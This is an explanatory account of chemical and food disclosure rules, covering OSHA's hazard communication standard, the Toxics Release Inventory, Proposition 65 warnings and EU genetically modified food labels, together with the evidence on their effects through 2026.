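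These rulings left the states more room to inform communities than to inform workers, and Congress acted on community information in 1986 by requiring public reports of toxic releases. The rulings also meant that when the Steelworkers succeeded in getting OSHA to extend the standard beyond manufacturing, preemption extended with it.

### From manufacturer to worker

The maker of a chemical knows what is in it but may not know how a customer's workers will use it. The customer knows that, but not how the chemical affects the workers. To combine what they know, the standard gives each company in the supply chain its own duty.

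Before a drum of solvent reaches a furniture factory, the manufacturer, or the importer if the solvent comes from abroad, must evaluate its hazards from the available evidence, though it need not run new tests. It labels the drum and writes a safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards that suppliers pass to employers (called a "material safety data sheet" in the United States until 2012). The sheet covers ingredients, health effects, exposure limits, protective equipment, first aid and what to do after a spill. A distributor that resells the drum must pass on both the label and the sheet.

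The factory must then keep a list of its hazardous chemicals and a written programme for managing them. It must label the smaller containers that workers fill from the drum, unless the person who fills one uses the contents immediately. Workers must be able to consult the safety data sheets during their shift. The factory must also train them before they start work with the solvent, and again when a new kind of hazard arrives. If the solvent contains a secret ingredient, the sheet may omit its name but must describe its effects. The manufacturer must give the name immediately to a doctor treating an emergency.

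A supplier's error in assessing a chemical's hazards reaches everyone further down the supply chain, since few employers have the expertise to check the toxicology. Employers also fail to meet their own obligations. In fiscal year 1990 OSHA cited more than 13,000 of them for having no written programme, its most common citation that year, according to Elinfonet's *OSHA Hazard Communication Standard*. Chemicals are in so many workplaces that thorough inspection is impossible. OSHA (1994) estimated that the standard protected 32 million workers in 3.5 million workplaces, which contained as many as 575,000 hazardous products.

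### One system for labels worldwide

The 1983 rule let manufacturers choose their own wording, so two suppliers could describe the same solvent differently, and an exporter might need a different label for each country. Governments agreed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio to work towards a common system. The United Nations published the result, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals, in 2003. The European Union adopted it in a 2008 regulation, and in March 2012 OSHA rewrote its standard to match.

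The system uses test results to assign fixed wording to each hazard. Toluene, a common paint solvent, is in category 2 for flammability because it gives off enough vapour to catch fire at about 4 °C and boils at 111 °C. The category covers liquids that can catch fire below 23 °C and boil above 35 °C. Their labels must have a flame symbol, the word "Danger" and the statement "Highly flammable liquid and vapour". A liquid that can catch fire only at 23 °C or above, up to 60 °C, is in category 3, and its label has the word "Warning" instead. Health hazards have similar categories. The safety data sheet now has sixteen sections in a fixed order, so first aid is always in section 4.

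Unions worried about how manufacturers would decide what counted as a health hazard. Under the old American rule, one sound study with a statistically significant result was enough to classify a chemical as hazardous, whereas under the new system the manufacturer must weigh all the evidence. The Steelworkers warned that this vaguer approach could remove existing warnings from many chemicals, as ISHN's *OSHA's overlooked gift to the chemical industry* reports. They wanted a cancer label on any chemical that bodies such as the World Health Organization's cancer agency had found to be carcinogenic. OSHA requires manufacturers to state such findings on the data sheet, which workers have to look up, but does not require a warning on the label because of a finding alone.

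OSHA revised the standard again in May 2024 to follow a later edition of the UN system. The EU also revised its labelling law in 2024, with rules on label format, advertising and online sales. Both then postponed their deadlines.

| Duty | Original date | Date as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US suppliers reclassify and relabel single substances | 19 January 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| US employers update labels, programmes and training for substances | 20 July 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
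| US suppliers do the same for mixtures | 19 July 2027 | 19 November 2027 |
| EU rules on relabelling deadlines, advertising and distance selling | 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2028, with a move to 2030 approved |
| EU rules on label format | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028, with a move to 2030 approved |

The American delay was short. OSHA wanted time to publish guidance before companies had to comply, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Extends Compliance Date for Hazard Communication Standard Rulemaking* (2026), though 19 organisations had also written to the agency in July 2025 with concerns about the new rule. The European delays are longer and have an economic motive. The European Parliament voted 441 to 108 for the first, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make industry more competitive. The Council of the EU approved the second in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times'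 *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), and it will take effect once the EU publishes it.

American workplaces were not ready when the employers' deadline passed on 20 November. Two weeks later, *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety drawing on 4 million safety data sheets, reported that about one in five sheets in workplace libraries were post-revision versions. Some of the others are not out of date, because suppliers of mixtures have until November 2027 and some chemicals need no new classification. But employers can train workers only on the hazards in the sheets they have received.

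### Accuracy, understanding and injuries

Several studies from the 1990s tested whether the information supplied was accurate. Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets*, had experts examine 150 sheets. The experts judged the health effects accurate on 37% of the sheets, the protective equipment on 47%, the exposure limits on 47% and the first aid on 76%. Only 11% of the sheets were accurate in all four areas. Information on chronic effects was more often incomplete than information on acute ones, a serious failing given that the workers who began the campaign had been worried about infertility and cancer. The study predates the harmonised system, whose fixed sections and categories should have made omissions easier to spot but do not stop a supplier from misjudging the evidence.

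Even accurate sheets would be hard to understand. In *Comprehensibility of Material Safety Data Sheets* (1993), Kolp, Sattler and colleagues tested 91 unionised factory workers in Maryland on four sheets each. The workers understood only about two-thirds of the health and safety information, even though they could look at the sheets while they answered. They did best on plain instructions for first aid and firefighting. They had more trouble with technical descriptions of damage to particular organs, and with telling immediate effects from long-term ones. On the job, workers may not read the sheets at all.

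Lawsuits have made the data sheets longer. O'Reilly describes them as booklets, written partly to fend off claims that the manufacturer had failed to warn. Employers also read the sheets, and may use them more than workers do. In 1992 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported that nearly 30% of the employers it surveyed had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of information on a data sheet. This is the best evidence of a producer response, and it fits the judgement of Fung, Graham and Weil that manufacturers choosing suppliers used the information more than workers did. But the survey relied on employers' accounts of their own conduct, and it could not show how much safer the substitutes were.

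It is still unclear whether the standard reduced injuries and illness, as OSHA predicted it would. O'Reilly, looking back after thirty years, called the benefit "presently debatable" and said the same of the idea that workers protect themselves better once they know the hazards. Comparing illness before and after the rule would be misleading, because reported illnesses in manufacturing of the kinds OSHA linked to chemicals fell 30%, from 53,800 in 1978 to 37,900 in 1981, before any employer had to comply. OSHA also acknowledged that official figures captured only a small percentage of cases. Cancers are even harder to count because they can appear decades after exposure, and in 2007 O'Reilly thought it might take several decades of epidemiological studies to show an effect.

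## Toxic release reports and California's cancer warnings, 1986–2026

In the autumn of 1986, two laws gave the public a right to information about toxic chemicals. On 17 October, President Reagan signed an Act that requires factories to report their pollution every year for a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. On 4 November, Californians voted for Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. People have to look up the inventory's figures, whereas Proposition 65 warnings appear on products and in places such as car parks.

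### The origins of the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people nearby. A smaller leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed in August 1985. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which mainly prepared towns for accidents like these. The act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a late addition that covered the routine and mostly legal pollution that factories release all year. In *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Graham and Miller (2001) trace the inventory to three senators and their staff, with advice from researchers working with an environmental group called INFORM. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to run the inventory, showed little interest. Most environmental groups weren't interested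 either, because publishing numbers seemed weak to them compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

Few such limits existed for toxic chemicals, however. By 1986 federal regulators had found an unreasonable risk in only one class of existing chemicals, the chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans. The inventory's drafters avoided a long argument over which chemicals to cover by combining lists that New Jersey and Maryland had already compiled.

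A manufacturing plant must report its releases of a listed chemical if it has at least ten full-time employees and, within a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. For each chemical, it files a standard form giving the pounds it released into air, water and land and the pounds it sent elsewhere. It can estimate these amounts instead of measuring them. It doesn't have to report how much of the chemical it uses, because industry groups argued successfully that this would add paperwork and reveal trade secrets. The EPA publishes the results more than a year after the releases. The totals are in pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen.

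### What happened to reported releases

The first figures, which the EPA published in 1989, showed 22,000 facilities producing around 6 billion pounds of reportable substances, according to Beierle in *Environmental Information Disclosure*. Industry had been unprepared for totals this large. When Representative Henry Waxman estimated in 1985 that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals entered the air each year, companies called the figure paranoid. Their own reports later put annual air emissions at 2.7 billion pounds. That total strengthened the case for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which set new controls on toxic air pollution.

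Between 1988 and 1999 reported releases fell by 46%, counting only manufacturers and the chemicals that had to be reported throughout. They had fallen 37% by 1993, but fell only another 10% over the next five years. Newspapers and campaigners used the data to publish lists of the top polluters, and Graham and Miller report that many executives' overriding goal was to get off the list by the next edition. They therefore began with quick changes to cleaning, maintenance and ingredients, and put off costlier redesigns.

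Fifty of almost 21,000 manufacturing plants accounted for 31% of releases in 1999. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the national fall in releases to rivers, lakes and other surface water. Their reductions did not need a public database, since one mill had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA.

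The inventory at first left out some of the largest sources. Mines and power stations began reporting with the 1998 data, and 108 metal mines reported 4.0 billion pounds of releases in 1999, compared with 2.3 billion from all manufacturers. The EPA (2024) put total releases in 2022 at 3.3 billion pounds, 21% less than in 2013, and said power stations drove the fall in air pollution. E&E News noted that total releases had risen 1% since 2021.

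### How much of the fall came from disclosure

The early evidence for disclosure came from the stock market. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the EPA first released the data in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The two studies suggest that investors punished polluters, who then cleaned up. But the firms whose shares fell most may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to remove, and might have cut more anyway.

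Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out a statistical flaw in this work. The EPA releases the data for every company on the same day. If oil shares fall that day because of news about crude prices, fifty falling oil stocks are counted as fifty separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction to the inventory in the share prices of petroleum companies. She tested only one industry, so her result weakens the earlier finding but does not overturn it. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found further evidence against the stock-market explanation. After the EPA lengthened the list of chemicals, plants belonging to privately owned firms, which have no share price to protect, improved faster than others.

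Bui's main study followed oil refineries, which had reported some of the steepest falls in toxic releases, and found that the falls were real. But the releases fell along with ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which the government already limited, and fell further where refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants. Refineries also released less, relative to output, in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxic pollution. Bui concluded that disclosure had contributed, probably because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules, but that other researchers had given it too much credit. Nobody can compare toxic releases before and after the mandate, because no one tracked them before 1987.

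Some of the reported fall came from changes in reporting rather than in pollution. A plant can count the recovery of a solvent as recycling one year and as part of the production process, which it need not report, the next. Graham and Miller cite a study that found such "paper changes" accounted for half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. If a factory uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical one year and 9,900 the next, it drops below the reporting threshold, and its releases appear to fall to zero. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a Harvard project, estimated that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts.

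Pollution can also move. Brett (2024), in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, cites a study of chemical companies by Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, who found that firms released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, without producing less waste overall. Tang found that after industries came under the inventory, American trade shifted towards imports from poorer countries. There is less evidence that firms switched to unlisted chemicals. Graham and Miller describe the incentive to switch. Bui found no sign of switching among refineries, but she chose refineries partly because they have little scope to change their raw materials.

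The reports vary in accuracy. Readings from the EPA's air monitors did not always fall as much as the emissions that firms reported. The news organisation ProPublica investigated alarming figures for cancer-causing emissions in Portland, and the figures proved to be wrong. Reports have become more accurate for at least one important substance, lead, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014).

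Brett goes further than most of these researchers, concluding that the inventory does not cause firms to reduce pollution. That is too strong, since Bui found some effect. Stavins and Miller also found that plants cut their releases more in the fourteen states that required them to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. No study gives a reliable percentage for disclosure alone, but disclosure's share of the 46% must be well under half if the threshold and paper effects were as large nationally as in these samples. Fung, Graham and Weil's rating of the inventory as "moderately effective" looks somewhat generous.

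Campaigners made the data easier to use for a time. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that ranked the factories near a given postcode by a rough measure of risk. The president of the chemical industry's trade association promptly warned its members that they would have to make further cuts. Environmental Defense later closed the site, and most other groups that had worked on the inventory stopped too.

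### Water reports in the post

The evidence is stronger for a later environmental mandate. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require local water suppliers to send customers a yearly report on the contaminants they had detected and any standards they had violated. Larger utilities had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could publish it less directly.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to estimate the mandate's effect. They followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003, before and after the reports began. Having to mail reports cut utilities' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The comparison group makes this design better than those of the inventory studies, which had no data from before the mandate.

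Water customers could not switch to another utility, as consumers usually would. An EPA review in 2011 also found that the public considered the reports confusing, misleading and alarming. Brett suggests that managers feared a public outcry, or noticed problems sooner because they had to compile the figures. The estimate comes from one state, and utilities collect most of the water samples themselves. Still, a broken drinking-water standard is a simple fact about the reader's own tap and is already against the law, whereas the inventory gives readers a total in pounds for releases that are usually legal.

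### Proposition 65 and the burden of proof

Lawyers from the Environmental Defense Fund and the Sierra Club helped write Proposition 65. Supporters, including Hollywood actors, campaigned under the slogan "Get Tough on Toxics". Oil, chemical and farming businesses paid for the opposition, and Governor George Deukmejian also opposed the measure. It passed with 63% of the vote.

Proposition 65 bars businesses from putting listed chemicals into sources of drinking water. It also bars businesses with ten or more employees from knowingly exposing people to a listed chemical without a "clear and reasonable warning". The state maintains the list, which has grown to about 900 chemicals, and businesses have twelve months after a chemical is listed to start warning people.

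Exposures below a certain level need no warning. For a carcinogen, this level is the amount that would cause no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed to it daily for seventy years. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is a thousandth of the dose that had no observable effect in studies. The state has published safe levels for many but not all of the chemicals. Someone who sues need only show that the product exposes people to the chemical, and the business must then prove that the exposure is low enough.

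Proposition 65 gives manufacturers a reason to want research finished, because a manufacturer without good data has no defence. Under most federal chemical law, by contrast, an agency must establish a hazard before it can act, so a manufacturer loses nothing while scientists argue.

Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and so can anyone who sues in the public interest after giving sixty days' notice. Courts can impose penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A private enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty and can recover legal fees from the business. A small group of law firms and their regular clients bring most of the cases. Nearly all of them settle, and most of the money usually goes to legal fees. This system gives California far more enforcement than the FDA has achieved for the nutrition label, at no cost to the state budget. It also rewards lawsuits that are easy to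 win, regardless of how much the exposure affects health.

### Test, reformulate or warn

Suppose a company sells 40,000 vinyl pencil cases a year in California and suspects that the vinyl contains a listed plasticiser. The illustrative figures below cover three years, or 120,000 cases.

| Choice | Illustrative costs | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Print a warning on every case | 2 cents a case | $2,400 |
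| Do nothing | 30% chance of an $80,000 settlement | $24,000 |
| Reformulate with a different vinyl | $15,000 for redesign, plus 15 cents a case | $33,000 |
| Test, and sell without a warning if the result is good | $30,000 for laboratory work and a toxicologist, plus a 10% chance of a $100,000 court case | $40,000 |

The warning is the cheapest choice by a wide margin, and it remains so if the pencil cases contain none of the plasticiser, because the company would have to spend $30,000 to find that out. Proposition 65 has no penalty for an unneeded warning. The result is over-warning, meaning labels on more products than the hazard justifies. (Some American bakers later made a similar calculation about sesame.)

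At a profit of $1 a case, switching to the new vinyl is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise lose more than 30,600 sales, about a quarter of the total, because of the warning. Shoppers who are used to these warnings are unlikely to react so strongly. But if a chain store that buys half the cases refuses any product with a cancer warning, the company loses $60,000 and will change the vinyl. Lawsuits can also lead to reformulation, since settlements often require it.

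### What the warnings changed

California's cancer warnings appear in hotels, car parks, coffee shops and blocks of flats, and on furniture and electrical cables. Companies that sell nationally often print them on goods for every state, because separate stock for California would cost more than the label. Brett finds considerable evidence that the warnings have done little to inform people or change what they do. This isn't surprising, since the standard text gives no idea of the dose or the size of the risk, and the warnings are too common for people to avoid everything that carries one.

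Producers' responses are much better documented. Brett relies on Polsky and Schwarzman (2021), who report that lawsuits under Proposition 65 have led firms to reformulate consumer products, change how they process food and install air pollution controls. They also found that manufacturers began asking suppliers about listed chemicals, and that other governments used California's list as a starting point for their own rules. In one well-known case, the state listed 4-MEI, which forms when manufacturers make some kinds of caramel colouring, in 2011. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers change the process, so their cans did not need a cancer warning.

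Most of this evidence consists of court settlements and individual cases, which show that firms changed products but not how much illness this prevented or how often the replacements were safer. Brett attributes the law's success to its legal mechanisms, particularly litigation, because the public reaction that companies feared hardly seems to exist. The pencil-case arithmetic supports this view, though retailers can also react on the public's behalf.

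### Shorter warnings, then longer ones

California made over-warning easier in 2018. New rules that August required the standard warning to name at least one chemical, but allowed product labels to carry a short form without naming any. The short form needed only a warning symbol, the word "WARNING", the type of harm and the address of a state website. Regulators had meant it for small packages, but companies also put it on large ones because they could use it without testing their products or knowing which chemical they were warning about.

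The state began trying to close this gap in 2021, and after several drafts a new rule took effect on 1 January 2025. The short form must now name at least one chemical for each type of harm. Businesses have three years to switch, so in December 2026 they can still use the old wording, and goods made and labelled before 1 January 2028 can stay on sale after that date. The new rule requires a company to find out, or at least guess, which chemicals to name for its product, but it barely changes the cost of an unneeded warning.

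### Glyphosate and acrylamide in court

The First Amendment has become the main limit on the warnings. In 2017 California listed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, which is a ground for listing under state law. The EPA and most other regulators had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Farm groups and Monsanto, which made Roundup, sued over the warning, and a federal judge blocked it before it came into force.

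In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the ban on requiring the cancer warning for glyphosate. California had offered alternative wording that mentioned the scientific disagreement, but the majority held that even this version was not "purely factual and uncontroversial", so the lenient Zauderer test did not apply. The warning failed the stricter test, partly because the state could publish its own view of glyphosate without making sellers print it.

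Acrylamide forms naturally when people fry, roast or bake starchy food, so it is in crisps, toast and coffee. It causes cancer in laboratory animals at high doses, but dietary studies have not settled whether it does so in the amounts people eat. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled against Starbucks and other coffee companies in a private enforcer's lawsuit, because they had not proved their coffee needed no warning. California exempted coffee from the warning requirement by regulation in 2019.

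The California Chamber of Commerce challenged the acrylamide warning for all food. A federal judge halted new acrylamide lawsuits in 2021, the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2022, and in May 2025 the trial court ruled that the warning violated the First Amendment. The appeals court had objected to the phrase "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Legally, the phrase can mean that the chemical is on the state's list, but a shopper would take it to mean that eating the food causes cancer. Companies could in theory write a more accurate warning, but they would risk a lawsuit over the new wording.

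Proposition 65 puts the burden of proof on the business, but under the compelled-speech test applied in these rulings, the state must show that the warning is accurate and uncontroversial. Scientific doubt therefore counts against the state, and warnings that rest on animal studies or on one agency's disputed finding are most at risk. Warnings about lead or benzene, whose dangers nobody seriously contests, are much safer.

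In 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that federal law bars users of Roundup, a glyphosate herbicide, from suing over the lack of a cancer warning. It then sent a $28 million award back to the lower court, as Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell* reports. The ruling concerned personal injury claims, but the principle seems to leave states little room to require cancer warnings on pesticide labels.

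Other states have taken up parts of California's approach. Texas has opened an investigation into contaminants in protein powder. Law360's *How Texas' Protein Powder Probe Reflects Prop 65's Influence* links the investigation to California's list and its safe levels. New Mexico went further and required a label on any product to which a manufacturer intentionally adds PFAS, long-lasting substances known as "forever chemicals". A federal judge temporarily blocked the requirement in 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*.

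## Labels on genetically modified food in Europe, 1990–2026

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose DNA scientists have altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. Most early commercial GMO crops had bacterial genes that let them survive a weedkiller or kill insects. In 1990 the European Community began to require approval before anyone released GMOs into the environment or put them on the market, but set no general rule for labels on food.

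The first GM food that many Europeans could buy was labelled voluntarily. In February 1996 the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling clearly labelled cans of paste made from tomatoes that the company Zeneca had genetically modified. The paste cost less per gram than ordinary tomato paste and sold well for more than two years.

Later that year, exporters shipped American soya to Europe with GM and conventional beans mixed together, and food companies used it in a wide range of processed foods. These foods had no GM label and were no cheaper. Shoppers also had little trust in food officials, because in March 1996 the British government had admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe.

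### From equivalence to detection

The EU's Novel Foods Regulation of 1997 required a label on any GM food that was not equivalent to its conventional counterpart, for example in nutritional value, or that contained a living GMO. It did not cover the GM soya and maize that the EU had already approved, which were the crops people were arguing about.

A 1998 regulation filled that gap by requiring a label on food made from these crops if it still contained DNA or protein from the modification. Laboratories could check for the DNA by copying a chosen stretch of it until there was enough to measure. In 2000 the EU extended the requirement to additives and flavourings, and exempted accidental traces of up to 1%.

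Inspectors could enforce the 1998 rule by testing a packet bought in a shop. But the rule required a label on a biscuit made with flour from GM soya and not on one made with oil from the same beans, because refining removes nearly all the DNA and protein. This distinction meant little to shoppers who objected to genetic engineering itself.

### Tracing ingredients on paper

The EU abandoned the detection test in 2003, making the GM label a full process label. *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) requires a label on food that contains GMOs or was made from them, whether or not any modified DNA remains. The EU justified the change by citing surveys in which large majorities of consumers wanted such labels, and the risk of misleading people about how their food was made.

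A second regulation, No 1830/2003, requires the records needed for this. Suppose a shipload of GM soya arrives in Rotterdam. The importer must tell the crushing plant in writing that the beans are genetically modified. The plant must tell the biscuit factory that the oil comes from GM soya, and the factory must print "produced from genetically modified soya" on the packet. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2003), each company must keep its records for five years. The authorities can also use them to withdraw a crop that proves harmful. Britain, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against the regulation.

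Laboratory tests cannot show whether a refiner has lied about an oil's origin, so inspectors have to audit the paperwork. The FDA had refused to list added sugars on the American nutrition panel because tests could not verify those either. The EU accepted this weakness in its own rule, partly because the beans could still be tested before they were crushed.

Tests also remained necessary for accidental mixing. Pollen drifts between fields, and harvesters and ships' holds carry grain left over from the last load. The 2003 rules therefore exempt traces of up to 0.9% if they are accidental or technically unavoidable, and the company must be able to show that it took steps to avoid them. The limit applies to each ingredient separately. If soya flour makes up 4% of a biscuit and 2% of that flour is GM, the biscuit needs a label even though only 0.08% of it is GM. A company that deliberately mixes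 in 0.5% GM flour must also label the product, because the exemption doesn't cover deliberate mixing.

Consumer labels do not cover the largest use of GM crops in Europe, which is animal feed. European farms feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it genetically modified. GM feed must be labelled, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it need not be, because the law covers food produced "from" a GMO and not food produced "with" one. Enzymes used only as processing aids are also exempt.

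When the European Commission later reviewed the rules, most national authorities thought the labelling ran smoothly, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The problems they reported included unlabelled products above the 0.9% threshold and labels with the wording "may contain" GMOs. The EU treated this wording as mislabelling, which ruled out precautionary labels like those common under Proposition 65.

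### Why the labelled food disappeared

In 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products. That August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged the work flawed, but by February 1999 GM food was a leading story in the British press. Within a few months Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé had announced that they were removing GM ingredients. Large retailers elsewhere in Europe did the same, and the tomato paste was no longer sold by the end of the year. GM-labelled food has been rare in European supermarkets since.

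A company had little to gain from keeping GM ingredients. For example, a hypothetical biscuit maker that sold a million packets a year at a profit of 20 cents each would save only €2,500 a year if GM oil cut its costs by a quarter of a cent a packet. Losing 12,500 sales, or 1.25% of the total, would wipe out that saving. Even a small group of determined objectors could therefore make it unprofitable to keep GM ingredients and label them, as could a campaign group that published lists of labelled brands.

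The 2003 rules cannot have caused this retreat, because they came four years later. By then the EU was writing a tolerance for accidental traces, partly to help companies that were already avoiding GM ingredients. The earlier label rules are a more plausible cause, but Iceland announced its policy before the 1998 regulation took effect. Public distrust was strong. In a 2001 survey for the European Commission, 71% of respondents said they did not want GM food, and 95% wanted the right to choose.

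People's choices with real money were less clear-cut. The economists Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux ran experiments in Grenoble in which shoppers bid for food they would have to buy. In one, published in 2002, bids barely changed when the only sign of GM content was the normal label on the packet, because most people did not notice it. Bids fell once the experimenters drew attention to the words. In another, published in 2004, 35% of participants refused to buy GM food at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% did not mind it.

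Field evidence also suggests that many people would have bought labelled food. Knight and colleagues (2007) set up roadside stalls in New Zealand and five European countries and sold ordinary fruit labelled as organic, conventional or "spray-free" GM. When the fruit labelled GM was the cheapest, a sizeable minority of European customers chose it. Some GM-labelled products stayed on sale in the Netherlands in the late 1990s, and Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and Vickner found little sign in Dutch sales data that the labels put buyers off. Both studies have limits. The fruit stalls offered customers a lower price and no spraying, which buyers of soya biscuits don't get, and the Dutch products were the ones that companies had thought worth keeping.

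The evidence suggests that most of the producer response came before any consumer response. Retailers acted on what they feared shoppers and campaigners would do, and there is little evidence that falling sales of labelled food forced them to act. Labels still mattered, as they would have shown campaigners which products to attack. The contrast with animal feed supports this, since farmers kept buying labelled GM feed in huge quantities and supermarkets kept selling the unlabelled milk and meat from animals that ate it. Cost explains part of the difference, because replacing the soya in animal feed is much more expensive than changing the oil in a biscuit.

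### Whether the labels gave consumers a choice

The economists Carter and Gruère (2003) argue in *Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* that compulsory labels did not give consumers the choice the EU had promised. Food companies changed their ingredients to avoid the label, so shoppers found only non-GM products on the shelf. People who would have accepted GM food for a lower price lost that option.

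Defenders of the labels can answer that shoppers had no choice in 1996 either, when their food contained unlabelled GM soya. The rules let people who wanted to avoid it do so. The law also allowed shops to sell labelled food alongside the alternative, as Sainsbury's had done with its tomato paste. If hardly any shops thought this worthwhile, the reason may simply be that a third of customers object strongly and few of the others care much.

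The defence is weaker for foods with a benefit that shoppers would notice than for soya and maize ingredients, where the lost option was worth a fraction of a cent a packet. The tomato paste had such a benefit, and companies had little reason to develop more products like it for a market where supermarkets had promised to stock nothing with a GM label. People who wanted to avoid GM crops entirely also lacked information about animal feed, because the labels on milk and meat did not cover it. Producers in Austria and Germany supplied this information with voluntary "Ohne Gentechnik" (without genetic engineering) labels.

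### Labels in China and Japan

Other countries with compulsory labels did not all lose their labelled products. The outcome depended partly on which foods the law covered.

| | European Union, 2003 rules | Japan, 2001 rules | China, 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined oil from GM crops | Labelled | Exempt | Labelled |
| Tolerance for accidental traces | 0.9% of each ingredient | 5% | None |
| GM-labelled food in shops | Rare | Rare | Common, mainly cooking oil |

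Japan kept a detection test, requiring labels only on foods in which modified DNA or protein survived. The rules covered only a product's three main ingredients, and only those that each made up at least 5% of its weight. Makers of tofu and similar foods bought non-GM soya and avoided the label. Imported GM crops went into cooking oil, soy sauce and sweeteners, which needed no label. Japanese shoppers therefore ate a good deal of GM food without being told, much as Europeans did before 2003. The United States later also exempted highly refined foods.

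China required GM labels on products of soya, maize, rapeseed, cotton and tomatoes, including oils. Soya oil labelled as GM has stayed on ordinary supermarket shelves. Lin and colleagues (2008) found that labels had only a modest effect on vegetable oil sales in Nanjing. China imports most of its soya, and nearly all of those imports are GM. Many alternatives to soya oil, such as peanut oil, cost more. Chinese supermarkets also faced no campaign like the British one of 1999. China's experience is good evidence that a compulsory GM label doesn't always drive a product out of shops, although that evidence comes mostly from one cheap staple.

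### Gene-edited plants and the end of the label

Newer techniques let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such techniques were GMOs under existing law, so their products needed the label. The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the law did not suit these plants, and proposed a new one in July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 17 June 2026.

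The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its genetic changes, with more changes allowed in plants that carry more copies of the genome. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide do not qualify. Plants outside category 1 fall into category 2 and remain under the old rules on approval, tracing and labelling, though companies may add a description of what the modification does.

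The EU has dropped the food label for category 1. If a breeder edits a potato to resist disease and the plant qualifies, the seed potatoes must carry the mark "NGT-1" and an identification number, and the plant goes into a public database. Crisps made from the harvest need no label. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, but accidental traces do not break the organic rules.

Part of the reason is that inspectors could not enforce a label. If an edited plant has the same DNA sequence as one that nature or a conventional breeder could produce, no test can tell them apart. The EU had faced a similar problem with refined oil in 2003 and solved it with paperwork. But an inspector who doubted the paperwork for the oil could test the beans, whereas some edited plants cannot be identified by testing at any stage of the supply chain. The main reason was a judgement that the plants are equivalent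 to conventional ones and carry comparable risks, which brings the EU back to something like its 1997 test. Just Food, a trade publication, describes the change as a shift in focus from the method used to make a plant to the genetics of the final plant.

Since the seed is marked, the EU could have required companies to pass that information on to shoppers. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's "Ohne Gentechnik" food producers, objects that the law leaves out tracing and consumer choice for most of the new plants and creates large obstacles for companies that want to avoid them. A food company can still contract with farmers to grow unmarked seed, but it will have to pay for the separate supply chain itself.

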